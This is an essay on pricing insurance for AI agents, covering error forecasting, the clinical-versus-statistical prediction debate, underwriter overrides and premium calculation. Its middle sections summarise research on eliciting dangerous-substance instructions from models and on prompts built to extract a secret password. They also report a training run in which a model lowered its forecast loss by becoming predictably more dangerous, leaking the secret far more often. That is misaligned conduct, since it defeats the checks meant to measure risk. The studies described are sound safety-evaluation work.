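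Researchers have since made this kind of test more routine. *PredictaBoard* (2025) provides a shared benchmark on which anyone can train a predictor on one exam, MMLU-Pro, and check it on another, BBH. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) more closely simulates a new release. It forecasts the benchmark scores of 27 models released after DeepSeek-R1 and up to GPT-5.1, using for each one only earlier models and a small seed test of the new model. The seed test helped more than adding more old models did. This result concerns whole benchmark scores rather than single tasks, but it suggests that after an upgrade, an insurer should spend money on a short test of the new version before buying more data on older models.

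Such methods depend on different models having attempted the same tasks, which hardly ever happens in business. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) measures this overlap as the share of one model's test queries that another model has also answered. The share is close to 1 on curated leaderboards and close to 0 in deployment. For example, two companies' invoice agents process different invoices. An insurer that wants comparable records would therefore have to make every customer run its agent on a common set of reference tasks, perhaps as a condition of cover.

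### How quickly error rates move

A new model release can change the risk considerably. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, the "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which the firm reported on four weeks after Argon. Both models ran at high reasoning effort on the same version of the test.

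Carbon is the better model by most measures, and answered 58% of the questions correctly, against 48% for Argon. But those figures imply that Carbon answered about 4.6% of all questions wrongly, against 2.1% for Argon. An upgrade that most customers would welcome therefore more than doubled the errors that could lead to a claim. The effort setting matters as much as the model, since Carbon at medium effort had a rate of only 4%.

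The measured rate also depends on the version of the test. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon, also at high effort, on the previous version. The new version dropped questions that were public or had become too easy, added others and revised ambiguous ones. Argon's rate changed by 11 points between versions, more than the 7 points that separate the two models. An insurer comparing the September figure for Argon with the October figure for Carbon would have concluded that the newer model was safer. Releases can also come faster than this: OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days.

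### Why clean tests reveal little about rare failures

Even if nothing changes, ordinary testing can miss failures that are rare and expensive. Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each test and the tests are independent. The chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for a small p gives

p ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, 3/n is the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 clean tests. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs some 474,000 tests with no second failure.

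Rates that low matter when the loss is large. If the agent makes a $1,000 mistake on 1 payment in 500, these everyday errors cost an average of $2 per payment. A failure that loses $1 million on 1 payment in 100,000 costs an average of $10 per payment, five times as much. Yet a tester who ran 3,000 invoices would probably not see this failure, and could then rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000.

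Running enough tests is expensive. Gemini 4 Carbon cost $7.76 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, so 300,000 tasks at that rate would cost $2.3 million. Processing an invoice takes far less computing than one of those tasks, but someone still has to know how each invoice should be handled. The tests must also be independent and resemble real use, so 300,000 slight variations on one template would be much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

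### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records only pass or fail doesn't show how close the system came to failing. Language models give varying answers to the same input, so an agent that rejects a forged invoice once might pay it on 1 attempt in 100. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance of such a failure, which they call the elicitation probability, for every test input.

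They then look at how the highest probabilities rise as the test gets larger. Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 forged invoices each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of fooling the agent, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 each have at least a 10⁻² chance. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of three. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold step, the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 each have at least a 10^−0.67 chance, or about 22%, and the most dangerous 1 in 100,000 at least a 10^−0.22 chance, or about 60%. So even if the agent paid none of the 1,000 forgeries in a test, the results could be used to forecast that one of the 100,000 it receives in deployment will usually fool it.

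Formally, they convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that among the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the fraction of inputs that score above ψ. They fit this straight line to the ten highest test scores and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions.

The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large, though mostly between tiny probabilities. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores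 did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, while the straight-line forecasts did so 34% of the time.

An insurer would care more about how common dangerous inputs are. Forecasts of this were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, or roughly a factor of six. An insurer could not run a business on premiums six times too high or too low, but the forecast does give an estimate, whereas a test that finds no failures gives only an upper bound.

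Jones and colleagues mostly read probabilities directly from the model's output calculations, which an outside insurer may not be able to do. The alternative is to run each input repeatedly, which takes more computation. When they tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew 100 to 500 answers for each of 10,000 queries.

It also relies on the strong assumption that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the real ones. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, such as people who forge invoices.

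### Training a model to fail predictably

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when this forecast goes wrong. The forecast works only if the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test set contains the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If one forgery in 5,000 uses a trick that no test invoice contained, the line describes only the other forgeries and can badly underestimate the danger.

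They found this problem in real data. They used chatbot users' prompts that were labeled "toxic" to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues had generated their queries for each substance from a single instruction, which may explain why their errors were less one-sided.

A better forecaster can't fix this if common inputs carry little information about rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During training they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "fit" set and a large "deployment" set, use the fit set to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error, which they call the forecastability loss. A model could reduce this loss by becoming predictably more dangerous. In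 one run without protection against this, the forecast improved but the highest chance of the model leaking a secret rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would raise a risk score.

In the main language-model experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a fit set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, and so the error itself by about eight. Training the model to be safer, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the factor was 14, but ordinary training for better performance achieved 15. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that changes the model as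 little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

These early results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters and mostly from artificial tasks. Training also needs a deployment-sized set of inputs, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested only new sets of the kinds they had trained on. Insurers face a further difficulty because only someone who can retrain the model can use the method. An insurer could offer better terms to a vendor that used it, but would need to check the result with measurements the vendor had not trained against.

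### What an insurer can do, and what it costs

Monitoring is the most direct remedy. Tracking the invoices takes little work, and a rise in unfamiliar suppliers or languages shows up before anyone knows which payments were wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, to forecast how much longer a system can run at low risk. Tracking that probability requires access to customers' data and repeated runs of the model.

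The insurer could rerun a fixed reference set every week to catch changes in the system. Ordinary invoices would make a poor reference set because even if the agent's error rate jumped from 0.2% to 1%, a run of 100 would still contain no errors 37% of the time. The set needs hard cases that the agent often fails, and the insurer then has to rely on the predictor to convert those results into an error rate for routine work.

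Retraining fixes more problems but takes more work. For a new model on familiar tasks, about 100 reference results may be enough to update a shared predictor. For a new kind of task, someone has to collect and mark examples. At five minutes each, 1,000 invoices would take a bookkeeper about two weeks. In the meantime, the company operates without insurance or with a badly priced policy.

Shorter policies limit how long a wrong price can last, but monthly policies mean more paperwork and let the insurer withdraw just after the risk has risen, when the customer most needs cover. A company that has promised its own clients a year of insurance may be unable to accept that risk. Even a monthly policy can span several versions of a model, since one model lasted seven days.

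The insurer could instead keep the annual policy and reprice it whenever the model version changes. The contract would also have to require repricing for changes to the host, effort setting, prompt or tools, and customers don't always know when a host has altered something. Repricing also makes upgrades more expensive, including those that reduce errors, and customers can put off upgrading only until the provider retires the old version. It would be fairer to reprice when the reference-set results change materially, whatever the cause.

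That trigger would still miss rare failures. A vendor that has run 300,000 tests without a failure must largely start again when it replaces the model, and few vendors could afford to repeat that testing every few weeks. The insurer will probably have to cap what it pays for the largest losses, because it can't measure the risk quickly enough to price it.

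## Is a statistical score better than an underwriter's judgement?

An error predictor with these weaknesses could still be better than an underwriter's judgement. Without a predictor, an underwriter would read the company's application, question its engineers about the invoice agent and set a price from experience. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas for about a century, mostly on predictions about people, and the experts have seldom been more accurate.

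### Meehl's question

The debate takes its name from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl used "clinical prediction" to mean whatever informal process goes on in an expert's head. Statistical prediction applies a fixed procedure to the data, based on past frequencies. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, restates the question as which method predicts more accurately, given a small set of possible outcomes and a fixed, suitable collection of data. Both methods must have the same data, which can include an interview if someone records it in a form the formula can use. Meehl thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

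Some psychologists rejected the comparison. Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because he will either reoffend or not, for reasons of his own. A vendor could make the same argument about its agent. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to doctors who reasoned this way that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be useless too.

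The earliest study Meehl found was by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who examined 1,000 Illinois parole cases in 1928. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as the type of offence and whether he had held a job, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Burgess's comparison with two prison psychiatrists is less clear, and accounts of it differ. In Pollock's extracts from Meehl's book, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, 85% and 80% of the psychiatrists' predictions of success were right, compared with 76% of the formula's. For predictions of failure, the figures were 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists and 69% for the formula. Recht gives the formula 86% for successes and 51% for failures. The psychiatrists could also call a case doubtful,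 while the formula had to judge everyone, but Burgess already knew how the cases had turned out.

By 1954 Meehl had found 16 to 20 studies comparing formulas with expert judgement, depending on how strictly one counts, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 comparisons, and Recht's summary of their results is that formulas were clearly better in 46%, about equal in 48%, and clearly worse in less than 6%. In a review of 48 comparisons by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), the formula did better in 52%, the expert did better in 10%, and the rest were about even. Formulas were about 13% more accurate overall. Experts often do as well as formulas, but the formula is still the better choice in those cases if it is cheaper to run.

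### Why crude formulas do well

The formulas in these studies were often very simple. A linear formula multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) asked how good the weights have to be. Dawes and Corrigan put the variables on a common scale and gave each one a random weight with the correct sign, positive or negative. They built 10,000 of these formulas for each dataset and also tried weighting every variable equally. The table gives average correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect.

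| What they predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, checked on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 students (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

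Even random weights did better than the judges, slightly for the psychiatric patients and by a wide margin for the students. Equal weights usually did better than weights fitted to past data. Dawes argues that this is because people are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. In one study, pathologists rated biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease on several features, then rated overall severity. The overall rating didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the pathologists' ratings of the features did.

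The study closest to underwriting is Libby's, on bank lending. Libby asked 43 loan officers to identify the 30 firms, in a group of 60, that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers chose the five financial ratios they wanted to see, and on average they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) report in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that a statistical method classified 82% correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better than that.

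Equal weights are useful to an insurer with few customers. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per variable before they do better than equal ones, so a formula with ten variables needs 150 to 200 cases. Until it has that many, an insurer could add up a checklist in which every item counts equally.

But a checklist total only ranks customers. Dawes defended judging formulas by correlation because most social choices involve picking the best from a group, such as students to admit. An insurer has to set a price, so it would still need test results or claims to convert a total into an error rate. It would also need to know whether each variable raises or lowers the risk. More assets relative to liabilities make a firm safer, but a newer model doesn't necessarily make an agent safer, since wrong answers rose from Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon.

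### The broken leg

Meehl's best-known example is a fictional Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will put the chance near zero, but a formula without a variable for broken legs will still give 90%. Similarly, an underwriter might learn from a phone call that the company has just lost the only clerk who checked the AI agent's payments.

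Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things, but wanted to count how often they are right when they do. Dawes tried something like this at the University of Oregon before the psychology department began rejecting graduate applicants below a certain score. He told the admissions committee that the cut-off was already in use, but secretly sent it low-scoring applicants who had some particular strength. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, an applicant above the cut-off had a comparable strength.

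There are exceptions, mostly in medicine, where an expert predicts better than a statistical score. Dawes and colleagues describe a study in which a critical-care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The doctor had examined the patients and so had information the formula lacked. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival in intensive care better than doctors did. This roughly matches Dawes and colleagues' advice to add factors that experts think matter to the formula and test whether they improve its predictions.

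### Does scoring on averages decide the result?

Recht argues that the formula wins almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. The reasoning is short. Let S(p, y) be the penalty for forecasting p when the outcome is y (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Group together all the cases with the same data x. If group x has nₓ of the N cases, and the event happens in a fraction qₓ of them, the average penalty is

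Σₓ (nₓ/N) [qₓ S(p(x), 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(p(x), 0)].

The bracketed term for each group depends only on the forecast and on qₓ, the frequency of the event in that group. So whatever the penalty, the best forecast for a group depends only on qₓ. Under a strictly proper rule such as squared error, the best forecast is qₓ itself. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

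An expert who judges similar cases differently makes worse predictions unless they have extra information. For example, 20% of the invoices that announce new bank details go wrong, and forecasting 20% for all of them gives an average squared error of 0.16. An underwriter who forecasts 0% for half of them and 40% for the rest, on an unfounded hunch, gets 0.20. But if the underwriter knows something that isn't in the data, and all the invoices that go wrong are in the 40% group, the same forecasts give 0.12.

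Recht calls the contest a rigged game, but the argument explains Meehl's result more than it weakens it. The algebra identifies the best forecast in hindsight. It doesn't show that a formula fitted to a limited record will come closer to that forecast than an experienced person will, or imply that random weights should beat trained judges. Loan officers could have learned from experience how often firms with certain ratios fail, so the finding that they did worse than one simple ratio is evidence about their judgement.

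The argument does show that judging by averages is a choice. A prisoner seeking parole may reasonably care more about his own case than about the board's success rate. An insurer has little reason to object to being judged by averages, since it pays the total of its customers' claims.

### How well AI underwriting fits

Averages are more useful to an insurer with thousands of small policies than to one with a few very high-limit policies, where one claim could cost more than years of premiums.

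The other conditions hold only in part. "Will this payment be wrong?" has two possible answers, but an underwriter must also work out the worst an agent could do with access to the payroll system, and what the policy should exclude. Meehl would have left those questions to the expert. Standard data on AI agents are also lacking so far. Libby's loan officers could ask for five ratios because firms already published comparable accounts, and the demand scales described earlier are one attempt at an equivalent for agents. An underwriter's experience is probably most valuable in choosing the features, since the studies found that people do this well.

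Future cases may also stop resembling past ones. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades after they become inaccurate. Experts have to learn about changes in risk too, and Dawes and colleagues point out that they rarely keep records of their predictions, while a formula can be updated systematically. Neither method works if outcomes bear no relation to past experience.

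### How well people predict AI failures

An underwriter's judgement about an AI agent is only useful if people can predict where such systems fail. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 18,972 examples of such predictions, using questions from 79 kinds of task. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and then revised the estimate.

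The researchers trained a model to reproduce these judgements and compared the predicted beliefs with the answers of eight language models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, as it might for someone who would use a model only if 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last with 0.379. At that weight, the score is close to the average chance of a wrong answer that people would have given on the questions the model failed, so they would have given GPT-4 a better than 60% chance, on average, of getting those questions right.

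They would have done almost as badly with the other models, since the highest score at that weight was only 0.392. The differences between models are too small to rely on much, the models are old, and the respondents were members of the public who saw only one answer at a time. Still, insurers mostly deal with agents that people trust enough to use, and overconfidence is most expensive with those agents.

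Vafa and colleagues also explain how a better model can lead to worse results. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve the harder problems will probably trust it with the simpler ones, and end up with more errors than a user of the first.

People seem to make this mistake because they judge AI by human standards. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) used mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its performance, and could keep doing so after seeing many results. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI system that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human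 Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than generative AI's.

People's judgements of how difficult a task is can still help predict a model's errors. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that tasks people find easy are generally easier for language models too, but that even larger models have no range of easy tasks they complete without error. *SciPredict* (2026) asked language models to predict the results of scientific experiments. The models' accuracy tracked people's ratings of each prediction's difficulty and feasibility more closely than it tracked the models' own confidence. An expert's difficulty rating may therefore be worth including in a predictor, even if the expert's final verdict isn't.

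Experience with AI may also help. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people work with an AI tool that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of diagrams. People used the tool less when it made more errors. Whether the errors came on easy or hard diagrams affected use mainly among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI. This last result was exploratory and concerned willingness to use a tool, so it is weak evidence about forecasting. Professional underwriters who see hundreds of agents and learn which ones failed might forecast much better than members of the public, although the loan officers were also professionals.

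### When predictive scores fail

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less impressed by predictive scores. In *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, they describe a tool that Toronto used to decide when its beaches were safe for swimming. The developer claimed over 90% accuracy, but if the water is safe nine days in ten, always predicting safe water is 90% accurate. On most days when the water was unsafe, the beaches stayed open on the tool's advice. Testing the water each day had been more accurate, and city officials hadn't checked the tool's performance during the summer.

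Another case involved data leakage, in which a predictor learns from information that wouldn't be available when it is needed. The software company Epic sold hospitals a model that predicted sepsis partly from whether the patient had received antibiotics, which often meant that a doctor had already diagnosed it. A later study found that the model did far worse than Epic had claimed and that 88% of its alerts were false alarms. An insurer could make the same mistake by training a predictor on invoice records with a "payment on hold" field that clerks fill in after finding an error.

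In the Netherlands, tax authorities used an algorithm to look for childcare-benefit fraud and wrongly accused 30,000 parents. The algorithm used dual nationality as an input, and no human reviewed its decisions. A company that pays too much for AI insurance is harmed far less, but it could lose business if a wrong score made it uninsurable, so it should be able to see the data behind the score and correct mistakes.

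These examples are consistent with Meehl's view that formulas must be shown to work on new cases, but they show that organisations often skip that step. The favourable reviews mostly cover formulas that researchers had tested, while a commercial insurer might buy an error predictor based on the vendor's own figures.

Even with an accurate score, an insurer still has to decide how to use it. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) accepts that statistical predictions of illness beat doctors' predictions, but argues that this alone doesn't prove patients would do better if doctors followed fixed guidelines. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules and doctors probably differed because they used different thresholds for calling a result positive. Which is better then depends on how harmful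 a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm. Similarly, an underwriter who turns down more companies than a rule based on the score would may predict equally well but worry more about large losses.

An insurer also can't learn from a score alone what would reduce the risk. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a statistician's notebook, makes this point about criminal sentencing, where predicting whether someone will reoffend under current conditions is different from predicting what a particular sentence would do. Likewise, companies that require two people to approve each payment may have fewer losses because they are careful in general, so an insurer that makes everyone adopt the rule might not see losses fall as much as it expected.

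### Letting underwriters override the score

An insurer could use the score alone, rely on the underwriter alone, or let the underwriter adjust the score. Unlimited adjustment has done badly in the few settings where researchers have tested it. In one experiment, people had to say which of two baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. On average, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they followed this rule less often, and both groups got fewer answers right than they would have by always following it.

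A study of 14 college counsellors found a similar pattern. Counsellors who saw a formula's forecast of a student's grades tended to make it less accurate when they adjusted it, although the result was only borderline significant. Seeing the forecast brought the weaker counsellors up to the level of the better ones. Showing underwriters the score may therefore help the least skilled, even if they can't improve on it.

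Some evidence supports a compromise. Dawes and colleagues cite a business study in which managers had inside information that the model lacked. Its researchers recommended weighting the model and the manager equally. Fixed weights prevent managers from dropping the model whenever they feel confident, but managers still get half the weight when they have nothing to add.

Limited, recorded overrides would suit AI insurance better. The underwriter could override the score only by naming a specific fact that the predictor didn't use, such as that the clerk has left. The insurer could cap the change at, say, 25% of the premium, and require the underwriter to write down the reason and a revised forecast before any results come in. The insurer should also count the overrides. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Toronto's officials defended their tool by saying that a human always made the final decision,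 but didn't answer questions about how often that person had overruled it.

It takes time to learn whether an underwriter was right to override the score. Suppose the score gives each of 20 customers a 5% chance of claiming within a year, and an underwriter thinks their risk is twice that. The insurer expects one claim if the score is right and two if the underwriter is, but two or more claims would happen about 26% of the time even if the score were right. With 200 such customers, the expected numbers are ten and twenty, which are much easier to tell apart. Comparing the agents' error rates in audited payments would give an answer sooner, because errors are more common than claims.

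The record will also be incomplete. If the underwriter refuses a company, the insurer never sees its claims and can't learn whether the refusal was right. If the underwriter's warning prompts a company to hire another clerk, the predicted losses may not happen, and a good warning will look like a mistake. An insurer could partly solve the first problem by accepting a few of the doubtful companies at low limits, and the second by recording any changes a company makes after a warning.

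When an underwriter's reason keeps proving right, it should become an input to the predictor, which would then apply it to every customer. Reasons that come up less often will remain matters of judgement. For a new kind of agent with no test results, the insurer has only the underwriter's estimate, and should record it as a probability so that someone can check it later.

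## How does a predicted error rate become a premium?

The insurer has to turn the estimate of an agent's errors into a price, whether that estimate comes from a predictor, an underwriter or both. The review *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026) describes the usual steps. Actuaries calculate the expected payout, add a loading for the cost of bearing uncertain losses, and adjust the rate as claims come in. An error predictor mostly helps with the first step.

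### From errors to dollars

Suppose the invoice agent pays 200,000 invoices a year and the predictor puts its average error rate at 0.5%, or 1,000 errors. Clerks and honest suppliers put most of these right. About 2% turn into claims, which average $8,000 each. The insurer expects 20 claims and a loss of

200,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 × $8,000 = $160,000.

If loadings take 35% of the premium, the remaining 65% has to cover the expected loss. The premium is therefore $160,000 ÷ 0.65, or about $246,000, which is $1.23 per invoice.

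Now suppose the true error rate is 0.8%. The agent makes 1,600 errors, the insurer receives 32 claims, and expected losses are $256,000, which is more than the premium even before the insurer pays its staff. The error rate can rise this much without the agent getting worse at either kind of invoice. With the error rates assumed earlier for routine invoices and for those announcing new bank details, the average rises from 0.5% to 0.8% when the share with new details goes from about 4% to 7%.

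Losses use up the entire premium at an error rate of about 0.77%, so the insurer loses money if the prediction is more than about 0.27 percentage points too low.

Expected losses also reach $256,000 if 3.2% of errors become claims instead of 2%, or if the average claim is $12,800 instead of $8,000. An error predictor doesn't estimate either figure, so even a perfect predictor could lead to a badly wrong premium.

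Luck matters too, mostly through the size of claims. If claims arrive independently and their sizes have a standard deviation of $16,000, the standard deviation of the year's losses is

√(20 × (8,000² + 16,000²)) = $80,000.

The $86,000 loading would therefore cover a year about one standard deviation worse than average. That is a thin margin for an insurer with one customer, but an insurer with 100 similar and independent customers would expect $16 million of losses with a standard deviation of only $800,000. Having more customers doesn't help if the predictor is wrong about all of them in the same direction. If the true error rate were 0.8%, the insurer would collect $24.6 million in premiums and expect to pay $25.6 million in claims.

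An insurer that distrusts its predictor can charge more. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies adopting AI, uses a multiplier of 2.95 to cover expected losses, unusually bad losses, expenses and capital. That multiplier would turn expected losses of $160,000 a year into a premium of $472,000, enough to cover losses until the error rate reached nearly 1.5%. The multiplier is an assumption, not a market price, and a company that expects to lose $160,000 a year may prefer to bear the losses itself. A more reliable predictor would let the insurer charge less for its own uncertainty.

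### Prices that cover their own claims

Actuaries have their own version of calibration. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) describes prices as autocalibrated when, at each price, customers' premiums match their claims on average. This applies to the part of the premium meant for claims, before loadings. When prices are autocalibrated, customers at one price don't subsidise customers at another.

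Autocalibration doesn't rule out subsidies among customers who pay the same price. Suppose half the insurer's customers have agents with an error rate of 0.2% and half have agents with 0.8%. Their expected losses are $64,000 and $256,000. Charging everyone $246,000 satisfies autocalibration, because there is only one price and it covers the average loss of $160,000 plus loadings. But the customers with the lower error rate pay almost four times their expected losses, and if adverse selection drives them all out, the remaining customers' expected losses exceed their premiums. With a predictor that could distinguish the two groups, the insurer could charge them about $98,000 and $394,000 instead.

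If the predictor ranks customers well but gets the amounts wrong, the insurer can correct the amounts with a method from *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023). The insurer sorts customers by predicted cost and fits a step function to their actual losses. The function never decreases, and each step equals the average loss of the customers in it. This method requires claims data. When there are few claims, each step has to cover many different customers, so a new insurer would have to start with a handful of price bands.

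### How much weight should a year of claims get?

After a year, the insurer has both the prediction and the customer's own claims. Suppose the prediction implied 20 claims and there were 32. The agent may be worse than the insurer thought, or the customer may have had an unlucky year. Insurers use credibility theory, a branch of actuarial science, to calculate how far to move the estimate.

A common version assumes that the number of claims in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events that happen at a steady average rate. The insurer doesn't know the rate, so it describes its uncertainty with a gamma distribution, which has mean α/β and variance α/β². If the predictor suggests 20 claims and the insurer thinks the standard deviation of that estimate is 10, then α = 4 and β = 0.2. After n years with a total of x claims, the new estimate is

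(α + x) / (β + n).

For one year with 32 claims, that gives 36 ÷ 1.2 = 30. The result is the same as a weighted average of 32 and 20 in which the year's experience gets a weight of

Z = n / (n + β) = 1 / 1.2 = 83%.

*Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open actuarial textbook, shows that for this model Hans Bühlmann's standard credibility formula gives exactly the same answer as the full Bayesian calculation. At the next renewal, the insurer would expect $240,000 of losses and charge about $369,000.

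For a company one-twentieth the size, with 10,000 invoices a year, the predictor implies one claim a year, and the same relative uncertainty means a standard deviation of half a claim. α and β are then both 4, so a year's experience gets a weight of only 20% in the price and the prediction gets the other 80%. A year without claims lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.8, and a year with three claims raises it to 1.4.

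The same rule covers both companies if the insurer measures experience in invoices. With E invoices of experience,

Z = E / (E + K),

where K is 40,000 in this example. A new deployment has no experience, so Z is zero and the price comes entirely from the prediction. Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, notes that new accounts in any line of commercial insurance get the benchmark price for this reason. An error predictor is therefore most useful for small companies and new agents. It matters much less for a company that has run the same agent on millions of invoices.

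The weight also depends on how much the insurer trusts its predictor. If it thought the standard deviation was 4 claims instead of 10, the same bad year would get a weight of 44% and move the estimate only to about 25. An insurer that overrates its predictor will therefore be slow to discover that the predictor is wrong. Insurers can estimate the standard deviation by comparing earlier predictions with later claims for many customers, but an insurer selling its first policies has to guess.

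Auditing payments can speed this up, as it can when the insurer checks an underwriter's overrides. If the small company audits 2,000 of its 10,000 invoices, the insurer expects ten errors with a standard deviation of five, and the audit gets a weight of 71%. But checking 2,000 invoices at five minutes each takes a bookkeeper about a month, which could cost a large part of the company's $12,300 premium. The audit also measures only how often the agent makes errors, so the share of errors that turn into claims would still be uncertain.

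### When the risk keeps changing

The gamma-Poisson calculation assumes that the claim rate stays the same while the insurer learns about it. Crash data from Waymo's driverless cars can test that assumption for a deployed AI system. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) uses 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the American road safety regulator between June 2025 and April 2026. They occurred over an estimated 116 million miles in four cities, an overall rate of 5.59 crashes per million miles.

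| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes | City's own rate per million miles | Weight on own rate | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 134 | 2.90 | 46% | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 254 | 6.98 | 39% | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 186 | 7.23 | 32% | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 74 | 10.15 | 12% | 6.12 |

These weights look surprisingly low, since Austin's 74 crashes get 12% while the invoice agent's 32 claims in a single year got 83%. The main reason is that the gamma-Poisson model treats all variation around a customer's average rate as chance, whereas Jang measured how much each city's crash rate varied across software versions and quarters. More of that variation means less weight on the city's own record. An insurer should treat 83% as close to a best case for an agent whose vendor keeps updating it.

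Jang also forecast crash rates in cities the model had no data on. For Miami, the 95% interval ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of about 250. The median forecast was 0.68, which is oddly low given that even Phoenix had 2.9. An insurer could do little with that forecast beyond setting a cautious first price and revising it quickly.

Borrowing data from the most similar deployments would help, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. Jang trained a model to measure the similarity of cities from their roads, population and accident records. Allowing rates to differ between cities predicted a left-out city far better than assuming one rate for all of them, but using the learned similarity measure did no better than treating all the cities as equally similar. In simulations, the measure's advantage usually showed up only once there were about twelve cities. An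 insurer that groups invoice agents by a similarity measure may likewise have to wait a long time to learn whether the grouping works.

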